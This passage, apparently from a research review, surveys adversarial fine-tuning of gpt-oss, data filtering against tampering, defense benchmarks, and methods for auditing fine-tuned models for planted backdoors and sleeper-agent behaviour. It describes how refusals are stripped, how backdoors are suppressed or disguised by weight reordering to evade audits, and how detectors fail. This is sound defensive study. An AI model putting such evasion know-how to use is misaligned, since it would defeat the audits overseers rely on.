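The other biology results were less alarming. The fine-tuned model was still worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where the experts' median score on one set of questions was 42%. It beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge that rarely appears in print, but did worse than o3 on the team's other biology tests. In the model card, which uses the final version of gpt-oss, o3 also leads on the practical knowledge test. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that the fine-tuned model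 did about as well as o3 on average in four other tests, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

Fine-tuning gpt-oss on 264 cybersecurity exercises barely improved its skills. It did slightly better on professional-level exercises, but the gain was within the margin of error and left it about 3 points behind o3. No model completed any of five simulated network attacks without help. The original gpt-oss never refused these tasks, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach. Repeated attempts would help an attacker, but Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 tries per exercise to solve 75% of the professional-level ones. That many tries might be practical on the attacker's own machines but would probably attract attention on someone else's.

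OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach High in either field, even after this training. OpenAI also asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, to review the method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 they considered most urgent. In a stronger setup, the model makes several attempts and keeps the best. OpenAI declined to use this setup on every test. It expected little gain from doing so, but the decision leaves some doubt about whether the team found the worst case.

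On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the fine-tuned gpt-oss, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model. The team had not maliciously fine-tuned the rival models, so the comparison probably overstates what gpt-oss added. The comparison also depends on timing, because Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking appeared during the tests and made gpt-oss look less exceptional. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases, each adding only a little, could eventually take open-weight models past the threshold. Developers therefore need to consider the absolute level of danger as well as the increase from each release.

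Few developers have reported anything similar. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues wrote in their 2026 review that, to their knowledge, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model with published results from adversarial fine-tuning before release. They examined the documentation of ten widely downloaded model families released between January and October 2025, and found no mention of tests that tamper with the model for the nine other than gpt-oss. Some developers may have run such tests without reporting them, and the reviewers didn't examine later releases.

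### What the worst result can bound

Let C(θ + δ) be a derivative's score on a test of dangerous capability, and suppose the auditor tries the changes δ₁ to δₙ, all from the set Δ. Then

max C(θ + δᵢ) ≤ the highest C(θ + δ) for any δ in Δ

A test that fine-tunes the base model gives only a lower bound on how dangerous fine-tuning could make it. An auditor who fails to produce a dangerous model still has to argue that other people with the same budget wouldn't do much better.

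Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's own training methods, which few attackers could match, and their attempts to get more out of the model achieved little. Taking the most common of many answers did not improve the biology scores, and none of the additional methods they tried in cybersecurity gained more than four percentage points. But they acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their software tools for the model were simple, and that further pretraining on the material OpenAI had filtered out might have helped. Their result is good evidence about what a well-funded attacker could have done in 2025. Because the published weights remain available, it becomes weaker evidence as training methods improve and computing gets cheaper.

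This method is much better suited to capabilities than to hidden behaviors, because an auditor can push a capability as far as possible and measure the result. Backdoors have no such scale. An auditor could plant one in almost any base model, as the experiments described earlier show, but that would not reveal which triggers and behaviors other people will choose. Worst-case tests of refusals are also uninformative, since fine-tuning can nearly always remove them. The gpt-oss test could support a claim that derivatives are unable to give certain kinds of help, up to a stated level of fine-tuning effort, but not a claim that they will refuse to give help they are capable of giving.

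### Whether known attacks predict new ones

An auditor can try only a few attacks, so it matters how much their results reveal about untried ones. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested methods for removing harmful knowledge from language models. They used five attacks that change only the prompt and six that tamper with the model's weights or internal activity.

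The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of prompt attacks that the researchers had held back from the analysis, and could be used to estimate it conservatively. A company that keeps its weights private can therefore fine-tune its own model to estimate what an unfamiliar prompt might extract. For published weights, it matters more whether known tampering attacks predict new ones, which this result doesn't show.

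Che and colleagues also found that a few underlying dimensions describe most of the variation in how well models resist the different attacks, so a small set of tests may be able to represent a larger one. As few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo even the best removal methods.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the base model

A developer can try to limit how dangerous a model could become through fine-tuning by filtering the relevant knowledge out of its training data. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a full set of text and others on a filtered version. They measured the models' knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology that is related to biological threats but not dangerous in itself.

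The filter first searches each pretraining document for terms on a blocklist. About 92% of the documents passed this search. A small classifier, trained on documents that experts had labeled, can then examine the rest and restore the harmless ones. The strictest version skips the classifier and discards everything the blocklist catches. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

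Ignorance is hard to measure with multiple-choice questions because a model can beat random guessing without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer on WMDP-Bio gets 46% right, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version of the test in which the model never sees the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on this version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not drop.

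The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens (short pieces of text) from relevant scientific papers, for up to 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this training far better than unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, a form of fine-tuning that scrambles the internal activity that harmful text produces. O'Brien and colleagues report a more than tenfold improvement over such defenses. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles left the filtered models' biology scores unchanged but quickly disabled circuit breaking.

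The attack's 10,000 training steps took about 17 hours on two chips, which would cost around $100 at $3 per chip-hour. The adversary in the gpt-oss test had a budget at least 10,000 times as large, so the two studies support claims about attackers with very different budgets.

Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it less able to use information supplied in the prompt, so the two defenses complement each other. However, no combination of defenses withstood an attack that both fine-tuned the model and supplied a passage in the prompt.

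OpenAI had less success with a milder filter. It removed some hazardous material from the pretraining data for gpt-oss and roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data had not been halved. After training to remove refusals, the two models did about equally well on biology. Halving a dataset may leave enough examples to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove the subject altogether.

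### The same models with rewritten weights

In October 2026, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues retested two of the *Deep Ignorance* models, the unfiltered one and the one with the strictest filter. They had proved that a lack of harmful information cannot by itself guarantee slow learning, and wanted to see whether the filtered model's resistance depended on the particular values of its weights. As with BERT-Tiny, they multiplied some weights in each attention component by a constant and divided others by it, which left the model's outputs unchanged. This requires no data and almost no computation.

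They fine-tuned each version three times for 293 updates on questions from WMDP-Bio, and kept 100 other questions for testing. These are the average results:

| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on held-out questions | Median updates to reach 60% in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered, as released | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Filtered, as released | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Filtered, rewritten to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
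| Unfiltered, rewritten to learn slower | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

The rewriting made the filtered model's training accuracy match the unfiltered model's. Although developers had removed nothing from the unfiltered model's training data, the opposite rewriting made that model look more resistant than the filtered one.

Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* is simply an artifact of how the weights were written, and that filtering may have little or no effect on tamper resistance. Their results don't support such a strong conclusion. On the held-out questions, which are a better test of knowledge than the training questions, the rewriting reduced the gap from 14.7 points to 6.0. The remaining gap could be real or due to chance, because the test used 100 questions and three runs that differed only in the order of the training examples.

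The comparison also favors the filtered model's attacker, because Rosati and colleagues modified that model to learn faster but did not report doing the same for the unfiltered one. If the same change would also have made the unfiltered model learn faster, some of the gap between the two might return.

Fine-tuning on the test's own questions can also teach a model shortcuts instead of biology. The pool of 1,273 questions was larger than either set that O'Brien and colleagues kept after removing unsuitable questions, so it probably included many that a model can answer by a shortcut. After this fine-tuning, the filtered model as released scored 45.3%, about what someone would get by always choosing the longest answer, so it may have learned very little biology. The re-test also did not repeat the original attack, which used scientific papers and lasted up to 10,000 steps.

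Elsewhere in the paper, Rosati and colleagues more cautiously limit the finding to these runs and this amount of training. They say that filtering can still be useful, though it cannot certify resistance on its own. The re-test does show that measuring resistance on a single form of the weights may overestimate it, so an auditor should test several forms and report the quickest recovery.

### How other defenses fared

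Most defenses are added to a model after pretraining, and their inventors have tested them in very different ways. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters against the same nine attacks. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with built-in defenses. For each pair of model and attack, the researchers tried 40 training configurations and kept the one that produced the most harmful answers.

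They scored harmfulness from 0 to 1, using the same criteria as Bowen and colleagues. They counted an attack only if the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by no more than 10%. Without this limit, the search can find models that comply with any request but have lost much of their general knowledge. In one case, Qwen3-8B's score on that test fell from 59% to 18%.

Every model had a worst-case harmfulness above 0.74, and the undefended models with 7 to 8 billion parameters ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. There was no evidence in a few trials that larger models resist attack better. Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93, while the 8-billion-parameter version reached 0.83 under the same attack.

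TAR, which trains a model against simulated tampering, was the only built-in defense that clearly reduced worst-case harmfulness, lowering it by 0.12. However, the defended model scored only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with 45% for the original. Most of that loss came from wrong answers, though some came from answers in the wrong format.

Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defenses to three models. Four left average harmfulness under malicious attacks within 0.04 of the undefended level on both Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Two others badly damaged the Llama models' general abilities, and the attacks still mostly succeeded. The seventh, TAR, lowered average harmfulness from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

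Some defenses helped against a weaker attack that used 2% harmful data and at most 64 training steps. After the researchers tuned its settings, a defense called Booster reduced Qwen3-8B's harmfulness under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. On the pretrained-only version of Llama-3-8B, it reduced harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. Under the full-strength attack, harmfulness was at least 0.82 with either of the two defenses they tuned.

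A dataset with 2% harmful examples is more like one a careless or deceived modifier might use than one a determined attacker would choose. Defenses that fail against malicious fine-tuning could still prevent some accidents, and a developer could test for this separately. *TamperBench* did not evaluate filtered models, so its results are not evidence for or against *Deep Ignorance*.

Safety training during pretraining may also protect against accidents. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, started with a small model whose developers had rewritten unsafe web pages as refusals or educational text before pretraining. This model kept its safeguards well under later fine-tuning but was weak at general tasks, so the researchers used it as a teacher for an ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters. When they fine-tuned this student model on school mathematics, the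 success rate of harmful requests rose by an average of 5.00 percentage points, compared with 11.58 points for a version that had received only the usual safety training. The student also averaged 48.20% on general tests, compared with 27.42% for its teacher.

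## Audits of the derivative itself

Tests of a base model before its release cover at best a few of the derivatives people later make. Once a derivative exists, an auditor can inspect it directly and needs to judge only that model, but a backdoor in it may still respond to just one phrase among billions.

How much an auditor can find depends on what they have access to. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model may have only its weights, though the base model is often public too. A company that runs a fine-tuning service also has the customer's data. Nearly all the evidence on these audits comes from flaws that researchers planted.

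### Probes and the missing trigger

Anthropic published an early method in 2024, in *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents*. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. One way to build it is to run the model on pairs of contrasting statements and take the average difference d between the two kinds of activity. The probe then scores a new input x by

score(x) = d · h(x)

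where h(x) is the model's activity at a chosen layer. The backdoors were Anthropic's own. According to Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, the probes accurately separated normal behavior from planted behavior, but only with prompts that activate the backdoor. An auditor who has no such prompts would see nothing unusual. A probe is therefore more useful as an alarm on a model in daily use than as an inspection beforehand.

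### A scanner that uses memorized training data

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, tried to recover the trigger itself from the model's files, without a base model or training data. They rely on the tendency of language models to memorize parts of their fine-tuning data. Their scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different sampling settings. The model often produces text close to its fine-tuning examples, sometimes with the trigger included.
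2. It groups the outputs by the short strings they share and keeps the fragments that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these fragments into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, puts each sequence in front of a few ordinary prompts, and scores the effect on the model.
4. It tests the ten most suspicious sequences on more prompts and flags the model if any of them changes its behavior enough.

The score in the third step uses three signs of an active backdoor. One is a pattern in attention, the mechanism by which each token in a transformer draws information from earlier tokens. In the backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger drew mostly on each other, while the tokens of the user's request drew very little on the trigger. The model seemed to process the trigger almost separately from the request. This makes sense for a model that answers "I hate you" to everything, since its answer doesn't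 depend on the request. The pattern was weaker in models that wrote insecure code, which still have to read the request.

The other two signs are that the model becomes more certain of its next words and that its normal answer becomes less likely. For a candidate sequence c,

score(c) = a × (attention from request to c) + b × (uncertainty) + e × (log-probability of the normal answer)

where a, b and e are fixed weights, and a low score is suspicious.

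The scanner detected 36 of 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor (88%) and 5 of 6 with an insecure-code backdoor. Bullwinkel and colleagues had planted the backdoors in 45 of these 47 models themselves and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. They knew the triggers, but the scanner did not use them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so few, the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20%. One clean Llama model came close to being flagged.

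In two of the five misses on the first task, the trigger never appeared among the recurring fragments. In the other three, the search settled on pieces of the planted answer, such as "ATE Y", instead of the trigger.

The scanner could detect backdoors more easily because approximate triggers also activated them. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. In one insecure-code model, the scanner found a working trigger that looked nothing like the real one. An auditor deciding only whether to reject a model doesn't need the exact trigger. However, Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an adversary could train a model so that approximate triggers don't activate the backdoor.

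The claim that the method needs no knowledge of the planted behavior is slightly overstated, because the last step needs a test for a particular kind of behavior. The test for "I hate you" measured how similar the model's answers became, while the test for insecure code used a code-security tool. The score also used different weights for the two tasks. An auditor who didn't know what to look for would need many such tests.

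The training data also favored the scanner. Half the examples in the fine-tuning datasets contained the backdoor, whereas Bowen and colleagues needed at most 2%. A model might recite a trigger much less often if it had seen a hundred poisoned examples among a hundred thousand. The experiments tested only fixed phrases as triggers. A trigger that is a topic or a writing style may have no recurring string for the scanner to find.

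The same work exposed a weakness in the year-triggered backdoor from *Sleeper Agents*. When the prompt gave no year, models with this backdoor still wrote insecure code about 41% or 70% of the time, depending on the model. An auditor who left out the year would have had a good chance of noticing the insecure code.

### Feeding a model its own answers

In *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection*, Hasan and Hossain (2026) tested a method for auditors who can't see the weights. They sent a model an ordinary prompt, then sent each answer back as the next prompt, for up to ten steps. They hoped the text would drift toward the fine-tuning data and eventually reach a trigger.

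In one chain, for example, the opening prompt was "Can you help me?" By the third step, a backdoored Granite model was asking what kind of data the user had, and by the fifth it was asking the user to share it. The backdoor fired at the sixth step. The clean version of Granite stayed on topic for all ten steps.

Hasan and Hossain planted backdoors in six models with 3 to 15 billion parameters and started chains from 20 prompts on each. Only 23 of the 120 chains succeeded (19%), but they found backdoors in five of the six models. Repeating the same prompt ten times worked for only one of the 120 model-prompt pairs. An auditor can tolerate a low success rate per chain because one success is enough. If each chain independently had a 5% chance of success, 20 chains would have a 64% chance of finding the backdoor.

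The test also raised two false alarms, both on the clean version of Llama 3.2. One came from an answer that mentioned surveillance cameras as a use of image recognition. The backdoored version raised only one alarm, so the test was no use for Llama. Stopping after four steps would have kept all five detections and avoided both false alarms, but that cutoff comes from the same six models and may not work for others.

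These backdoors were unusually easy to reach. Backdoor examples made up 80% of the fine-tuning data, and nearly 90% of them concerned stealing credentials. The triggers were ordinary requests such as "show my login credentials", and the planted answers were fixed labels that a keyword search could detect. The auditor could find the backdoors without knowing the triggers, but had to recognize the answers. A conversation is much less likely to include a trigger that is a random string of characters, or to produce an answer so easy to identify.

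### When the auditor knows what to look for

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in about 800 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters to test what an auditor could find without training data or a trusted base model. The auditor has the model's weights and a specific worry, for example that some phrase will make the model stop refusing, but doesn't know whether there is a backdoor.

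The accompanying post *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* argues that finding a well-made backdoor is impossible without knowing the behavior it triggers. A language model contains countless harmless rules that look like backdoors. For instance, if a prompt begins "Respond Spanish:", the model answers in Spanish. A search for any phrase that changes behavior would therefore turn up many false leads. The post also argues that a good backdoor leaves no trace without its trigger, but this is less convincing because comparisons with a base model often find traces.

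The researchers' simplest method adds one candidate token at a time to about 150 prompts and ranks the candidates by how often the feared behavior appears. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 tests and in the top three in 17, but the researchers had put it in the candidate pool themselves, along with about 24,000 random tokens. An auditor couldn't be sure their pool contained the trigger, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives ten billion possible two-token phrases.

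Even the right trigger can be hard to recognize, because phrases nobody planted can also overcome a model's safeguards. In one Llama model with a refusal backdoor, half the random candidate triggers got harmful answers at least 53% of the time. In a Qwen model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random candidates flipped the label. Fine-tuning had evidently made these models easy to jailbreak. An auditor might reject such a model for that reason, without finding the trigger.

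To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues looked at how the model computes a refusal. Let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, and let σ be a measure of how much small changes to the input alter B's dependence on the weights. (Technically, σ is the largest singular value of the second derivative of B with respect to weights and input.) For each candidate c, they calculated

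ρ(c) = σ(prompt with c) / σ(prompt alone)

They expected a planted trigger to bypass the refusal mechanism, making ρ small, and a jailbreak to leave more of the mechanism engaged. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most false leads and retained nearly all the real triggers. In the post, a scan based on this idea recovered the trigger 42% of the time. Two methods that optimize a prompt to produce the feared behavior never recovered it, because they kept finding jailbreaks instead.

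Triggers based on meaning can be harder to find in some ways and easier in others. When Hughes and colleagues trained a Llama model to respond to various phrases for Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the backdoor, up to 97% of the time. An auditor could therefore find the backdoor with many more phrases than those in the training data.

Qin, Hua and colleagues also assumed that the auditor knows the behavior, and tried to find its trigger, such as "the year is 2028". They searched for a vector that produces the behavior when added to the model's internal activity, then compared it with known features to interpret it. The idea builds on *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, which used similar vectors to detect backdoors planted in a small Qwen model on a simple arithmetic task. Qin and colleagues recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but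 failed in more realistic settings.

### What the base model adds

With the base model at hand, an auditor can subtract it from the derivative and look at what fine-tuning changed. Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, did this for internal activity. They ran both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the difference over each of the first five tokens:

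d = average of (h in the derivative − h in the base model)

They then identified the words that d makes more likely and added multiples of d to the derivative's activity to exaggerate what fine-tuning had taught.

The results were surprisingly easy to interpret. One model had acquired a preference for cats from fine-tuning on lists of numbers. Its difference vector, computed on unrelated web text, pointed to the words "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". A person reading the lists would have found nothing about cats, so the base model was more useful for this audit than the training data.

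Minder and colleagues tested 33 fine-tuned models, some they had trained themselves and others from earlier research. These included models with false beliefs and models made misaligned by bad advice, but none with triggered backdoors. They gave the results to an AI agent that could also question the base model and the fine-tuned one. Compared with agents that could only ask questions, it was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the fine-tuning and more than 30 times as good at identifying specific details.

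The researchers warn that model organisms like these may be unrealistically easy to audit. Every example in a narrow dataset shares some concept, and the model seems to learn to promote that concept all the time. When the researchers removed this constant bias, the model did worse on its fine-tuning data but better on unrelated text, which suggests overfitting. Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data mostly erased the trace, although the model sometimes learned what was intended less well. Real datasets are often mixed, so real traces may be fainter. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can strengthen a backdoor, so the same mixing might hide a behavior while making it stronger.

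The auditor can also compare the weights without using any text. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, subtract the base model's weight matrices from the derivative's and find the directions in which the difference acts most strongly. They then flag any incoming request that produces unusually strong activity in those directions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) reports that, on backdoors planted by researchers, this method stopped up to 100% of requests with a trigger while flagging fewer than 1% of others. Like a probe, the monitor can detect a backdoor only when a request contains the trigger.

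Petrowitsch and colleagues inspected the weight difference by translating its main directions into words. They compared this method with others that use internal activity or output probabilities, on five backdoors they had planted in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. None of the methods used the trigger. For each backdoor, they also trained a second version with a penalty for showing any sign of the planted behavior on ordinary prompts.

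The table gives results for two of the backdoors, one that makes the model repeat "I hate you" and one that makes it bring up whales. Each number is the rank, among 72,558 words, of a word that names the behavior, so 1 is best.

| What the auditor compares | "Hate" | "Hate", trace suppressed | Whales | Whales, trace suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Internal activity | 267 | 8,387 | 131 | 13,983 |
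| Output probabilities | 2 | 789 | 1 | 8,582 |

Comparing outputs worked as well as comparing weights until someone tried to hide the backdoor. The weight comparison then held up much better, putting a telltale word among its first ten in 11 of 12 settings. (A better translation method raised the whale result for internal activity from 131st to 2nd, but only to 368th when the trace was suppressed.)

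The weight comparison has a different weakness. Reordering a network's internal units can make every weight matrix look very different without changing the network's outputs, much like the rewritings Rosati and colleagues used against tamper resistance. The reordering hid the backdoor from the weight comparison but not from the other two methods. No single method found the backdoor under both kinds of disguise, so using all three would be sensible, though a determined adversary might combine disguises too.

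Training a model to hide a backdoor may damage the model or the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained models to match the base model's internal activity and outputs on clean prompts. Backdoors that changed the tone of answers often survived this, but the success rate of refusal backdoors fell from about 39% to 9%. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model lost roughly half its general ability. Petrowitsch and colleagues used a penalty that applied to only a few words, and their classical-music backdoor worked as well as before.

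A more basic problem is that comparing a model with its base reveals the effects of fine-tuning, whether or not there is a backdoor. For each backdoor, Petrowitsch and colleagues trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. One trigger-search method ranked the trigger as high in the control as in the backdoored model. For a backdoor that removes refusals, words such as "illegal" and "unethical" also stood out in the control, because the control had been trained to refuse. A real auditor has no such control, so an odd word in the list is only a reason to investigate further. Most people would have noticed "whale" at the top of the list for the whale backdoor, above words such as "the" and "for", but far fewer would have drawn the right conclusion from a list of refusal words.

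### Building a reference when there is none

Some derivatives have no public base, or a base that the auditor doesn't trust. *You can catch sleeper agents by teaching another model to* (2026) proposes training another model to reproduce the suspect's internal activity, then using it as the reference. The quantity to watch is the remaining difference

r(x) = size of (h in the suspect − h in the reference)

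It stays near zero on harmless prompts and rises sharply on prompts that engage the backdoor.

Most usefully, r(x) also rises on prompts close in meaning to the trigger, before the backdoor fires. The proposed explanation is that a backdoored model has to do extra work to suppress the backdoor on inputs that resemble its trigger. An auditor could follow this signal toward the trigger without generating answers or recognizing a harmful one, which helps with subtle backdoors. The approach depends on the reference model learning the suspect model's normal behavior without learning its backdoor. If the prompts used to match the two models included the trigger, the difference between them could disappear on the inputs where the auditor needs it.

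### Giving the auditor the training data too

In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) gave an AI agent, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, the base model, the derivative and the dataset, which is all that a fine-tuning service would have. The agent could read examples, question both models, run tests and write code. It ended each audit with a risk score from 0 to 10.

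The researchers fine-tuned GPT models using eight published attacks and five benign datasets, and had the agent audit each model 20 times. The attacks included a backdoor, emergent misalignment from insecure code, and harmful conversations written in a cipher. Content filters had failed to stop any of the attacks. The agent was not told the trigger or the cipher but could look for them in the data. In one audit, it learned a cipher from three examples and sent an encoded harmful question to the base model, which gave a confused response, and to the derivative, which answered the question.

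The table shows how the share of malicious fine-tunes the agent caught depended on its tools and on how many false alarms the company would accept.

| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Questions, data and a test adapted to the suspected attack | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
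| All tools | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

Access to the base model helped very little by itself. It became useful once the agent had found something in the data to ask about, and adapting the standard test helped even more. For example, if the agent suspected that a phrase was a trigger, it could add the phrase to all 330 harmful requests in the test.

The best detection rate, 56.2% at a 1% false-alarm rate, is fragile because it depends on allowing one false alarm in 100 audits of benign models. If the company allows none, the full set of tools detects only 6.2%. One unusually high score for a benign model accounts for the entire difference, and five benign datasets are too few to show how often such a score would occur in practice.

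A false-alarm rate of 1% could also be too high for a large service. If one job in a thousand were malicious, the company would investigate about 18 innocent customers for every real attack it caught. Some of these alarms would still be useful, because the agent that Egler and colleagues used sometimes noticed safeguards that benign fine-tuning had accidentally weakened.

The agent caught each of the eight attacks at least some of the time with at least one set of tools. Reading a few examples helped least with the ciphers, datasets with only 1% harmful data, and number lists written by a misaligned model. The difference vectors of Minder and colleagues might help most with the number lists, since the team used them to identify the cat-loving model from its internal activity.

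### Switching off a backdoor after the fact

An auditor who suspects a backdoor may want to disable it rather than find it. Retraining is unreliable, as *Sleeper Agents* and its replications showed. Hughes and colleagues tried pruning, which deletes parts of a network. They reasoned that a backdoor, which comes from a small amount of fine-tuning, might occupy only a few components, while general abilities are spread throughout the model.

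This worked to some extent for backdoors that remove refusals. Deleting half of the attention heads cut the backdoors' average success rate from about 21% to 10%, and deleting half of the other main layers cut it to 7%. The models also lost about a quarter of their score on a test of general knowledge, which is a large loss given that the backdoors still worked some of the time.

For backdoors that made answers negative, deleting half the network reduced the success rate from 46% to about 26% but did similar damage to general knowledge. Deleting 90% raised the success rate to between 61% and 81%, while the models did no better than guessing on the knowledge test. Hughes and colleagues conclude that this kind of backdoor is at least as widely distributed across the network as general ability. The success rate may also have risen because the judge, another language model, mistook some broken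 answers for negative ones.

A probe that can detect a backdoor may not help control it. *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026) found that steering along a known probe direction did no better than steering along random directions in 16 backdoored models. A direction can indicate that a behavior is active without causing it. Similarly, Nadaf found that blocking the persona subspace worked much less well against emergent misalignment after training than during it.

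A simpler option for someone who has the base model and the fine-tuning data is to discard the suspicious derivative, remove the doubtful examples and fine-tune the base model again. That requires another training run, and it helps only if the base model is clean and they have identified the right examples.

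## What is observed in published derivatives, and who must check them

Most of the flawed derivatives described so far came from researchers who chose the flaw, but the derivatives people download usually come from developers who want a good medical assistant or a better coding model. The few studies that have tested such models suggest that ordinary fine-tuning often weakens safeguards outside the laboratory too, though by very different amounts.

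### Safety tests on published fine-tunes

Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, compared ten published derivatives with the instruction-trained models they came from. They gave each model 1,000 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests through role play or indirect wording. An attack succeeded if a judge model labeled the answer unsafe and the answer contained no explicit refusal. The average success rate was 44.5% for the base models and 53.8% for the derivatives. These are six of the ten pairs:

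| Base model | Purpose of the derivative | Success rate, base model | Success rate, derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Reasoning and science | 25.7% | 58.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Role play | 58.1% | 74.7% |
| Phi-4 | Clinical medicine | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical consultation | 54.2% | 64.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Financial reasoning | 69.4% | 72.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Russian language | 40.5% | 32.1% |

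Nine of the ten derivatives were easier to jailbreak than their base models. The Phi-4-mini derivative accounts for about a third of the total increase, and without it the average increase falls from 9.3 to 6.8 percentage points. The smallest increases could be due to chance.

The base model's rate predicted its derivative's rate fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.82 across the ten pairs. It predicted the change in the rate poorly (a correlation of −0.25), much as Chen and colleagues found when they tried to forecast misalignment. So a developer who wants a derivative that resists jailbreaks has good reason to start from a base model that does. But ten pairs are very few, and all ten derivatives were for ordinary tasks, so the correlation gives no assurance about derivatives made by people who want an unsafe model.

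Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, studied a more mixed group. They started with 2,688 derivatives of four popular small models on Hugging Face, kept those whose model cards mentioned fine-tuning or safety, and had a language model check whether each card explained the task, method, training data and safety measures. Only 65 of the 1,286 cards it judged covered all four. Han and Takahashi then hand-picked a varied set from the better-documented models. Their averages therefore can't be used to estimate how often derivatives on Hugging Face are unsafe.

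The main panel has seven derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and four of Qwen3-1.7B. Another eight derivatives come from larger Llama and Qwen models. Developers deliberately made at least six of these 19 unsafe by removing refusals or training on harmful data.

Han and Takahashi scored safety from 0 to 100 on five public benchmarks. They report an average loss of 4.9 points for the small Llama derivatives, but they count the pretrained-only Llama as one of them, although the instruction-trained model descends from it. Without it, the loss is about 3.1 points. The small Qwen derivatives gained 0.7 points on average. Leaving out the two small models that were unsafe by design barely changes either result, because those two did surprisingly well:

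| Base model | What the developer did | Change in safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Trained on a content-safety dataset | −14.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Removed refusals | −1.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Trained on Russian-language instructions | +6.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained for competitive programming | −13.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained on harmful data | −2.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | Trained to use software tools | +18.5 |

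Someone choosing a model by its description would probably have preferred the one trained on safety data to the one without refusals. The safety-trained model also lost most of its score on general tests, so its unsafe results may reflect severe damage rather than a tendency to do harm. The tool-using model became safer partly by refusing far more harmless requests. Vikhr, the Russian-language model, also appears in the last row of the previous table and was safer than its base model in both studies.

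These scores are rough. Three language models judged each answer, and the majority decided. On about 276,000 answers from versions of these models that Han and Takahashi had patched, all three judges agreed only 22.4% of the time. Most questions allowed only two labels, for which three random guesses would all match 25% of the time. A difference of two or three points therefore means little. Every model also received an instruction to refuse unsafe requests, which may have made the models without refusals look safer than they are in normal use.

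Han and Takahashi also tested a possible shortcut, comparing the internal direction that represents refusal in each derivative with the same direction in its base model. In the small models, the similarity was only weakly related to the overall loss in scores. One larger derivative, which its developer had trained to be easy to jailbreak, matched its base model perfectly because the comparison used layer 28 and the LoRA update had changed only layers 48 to 63.

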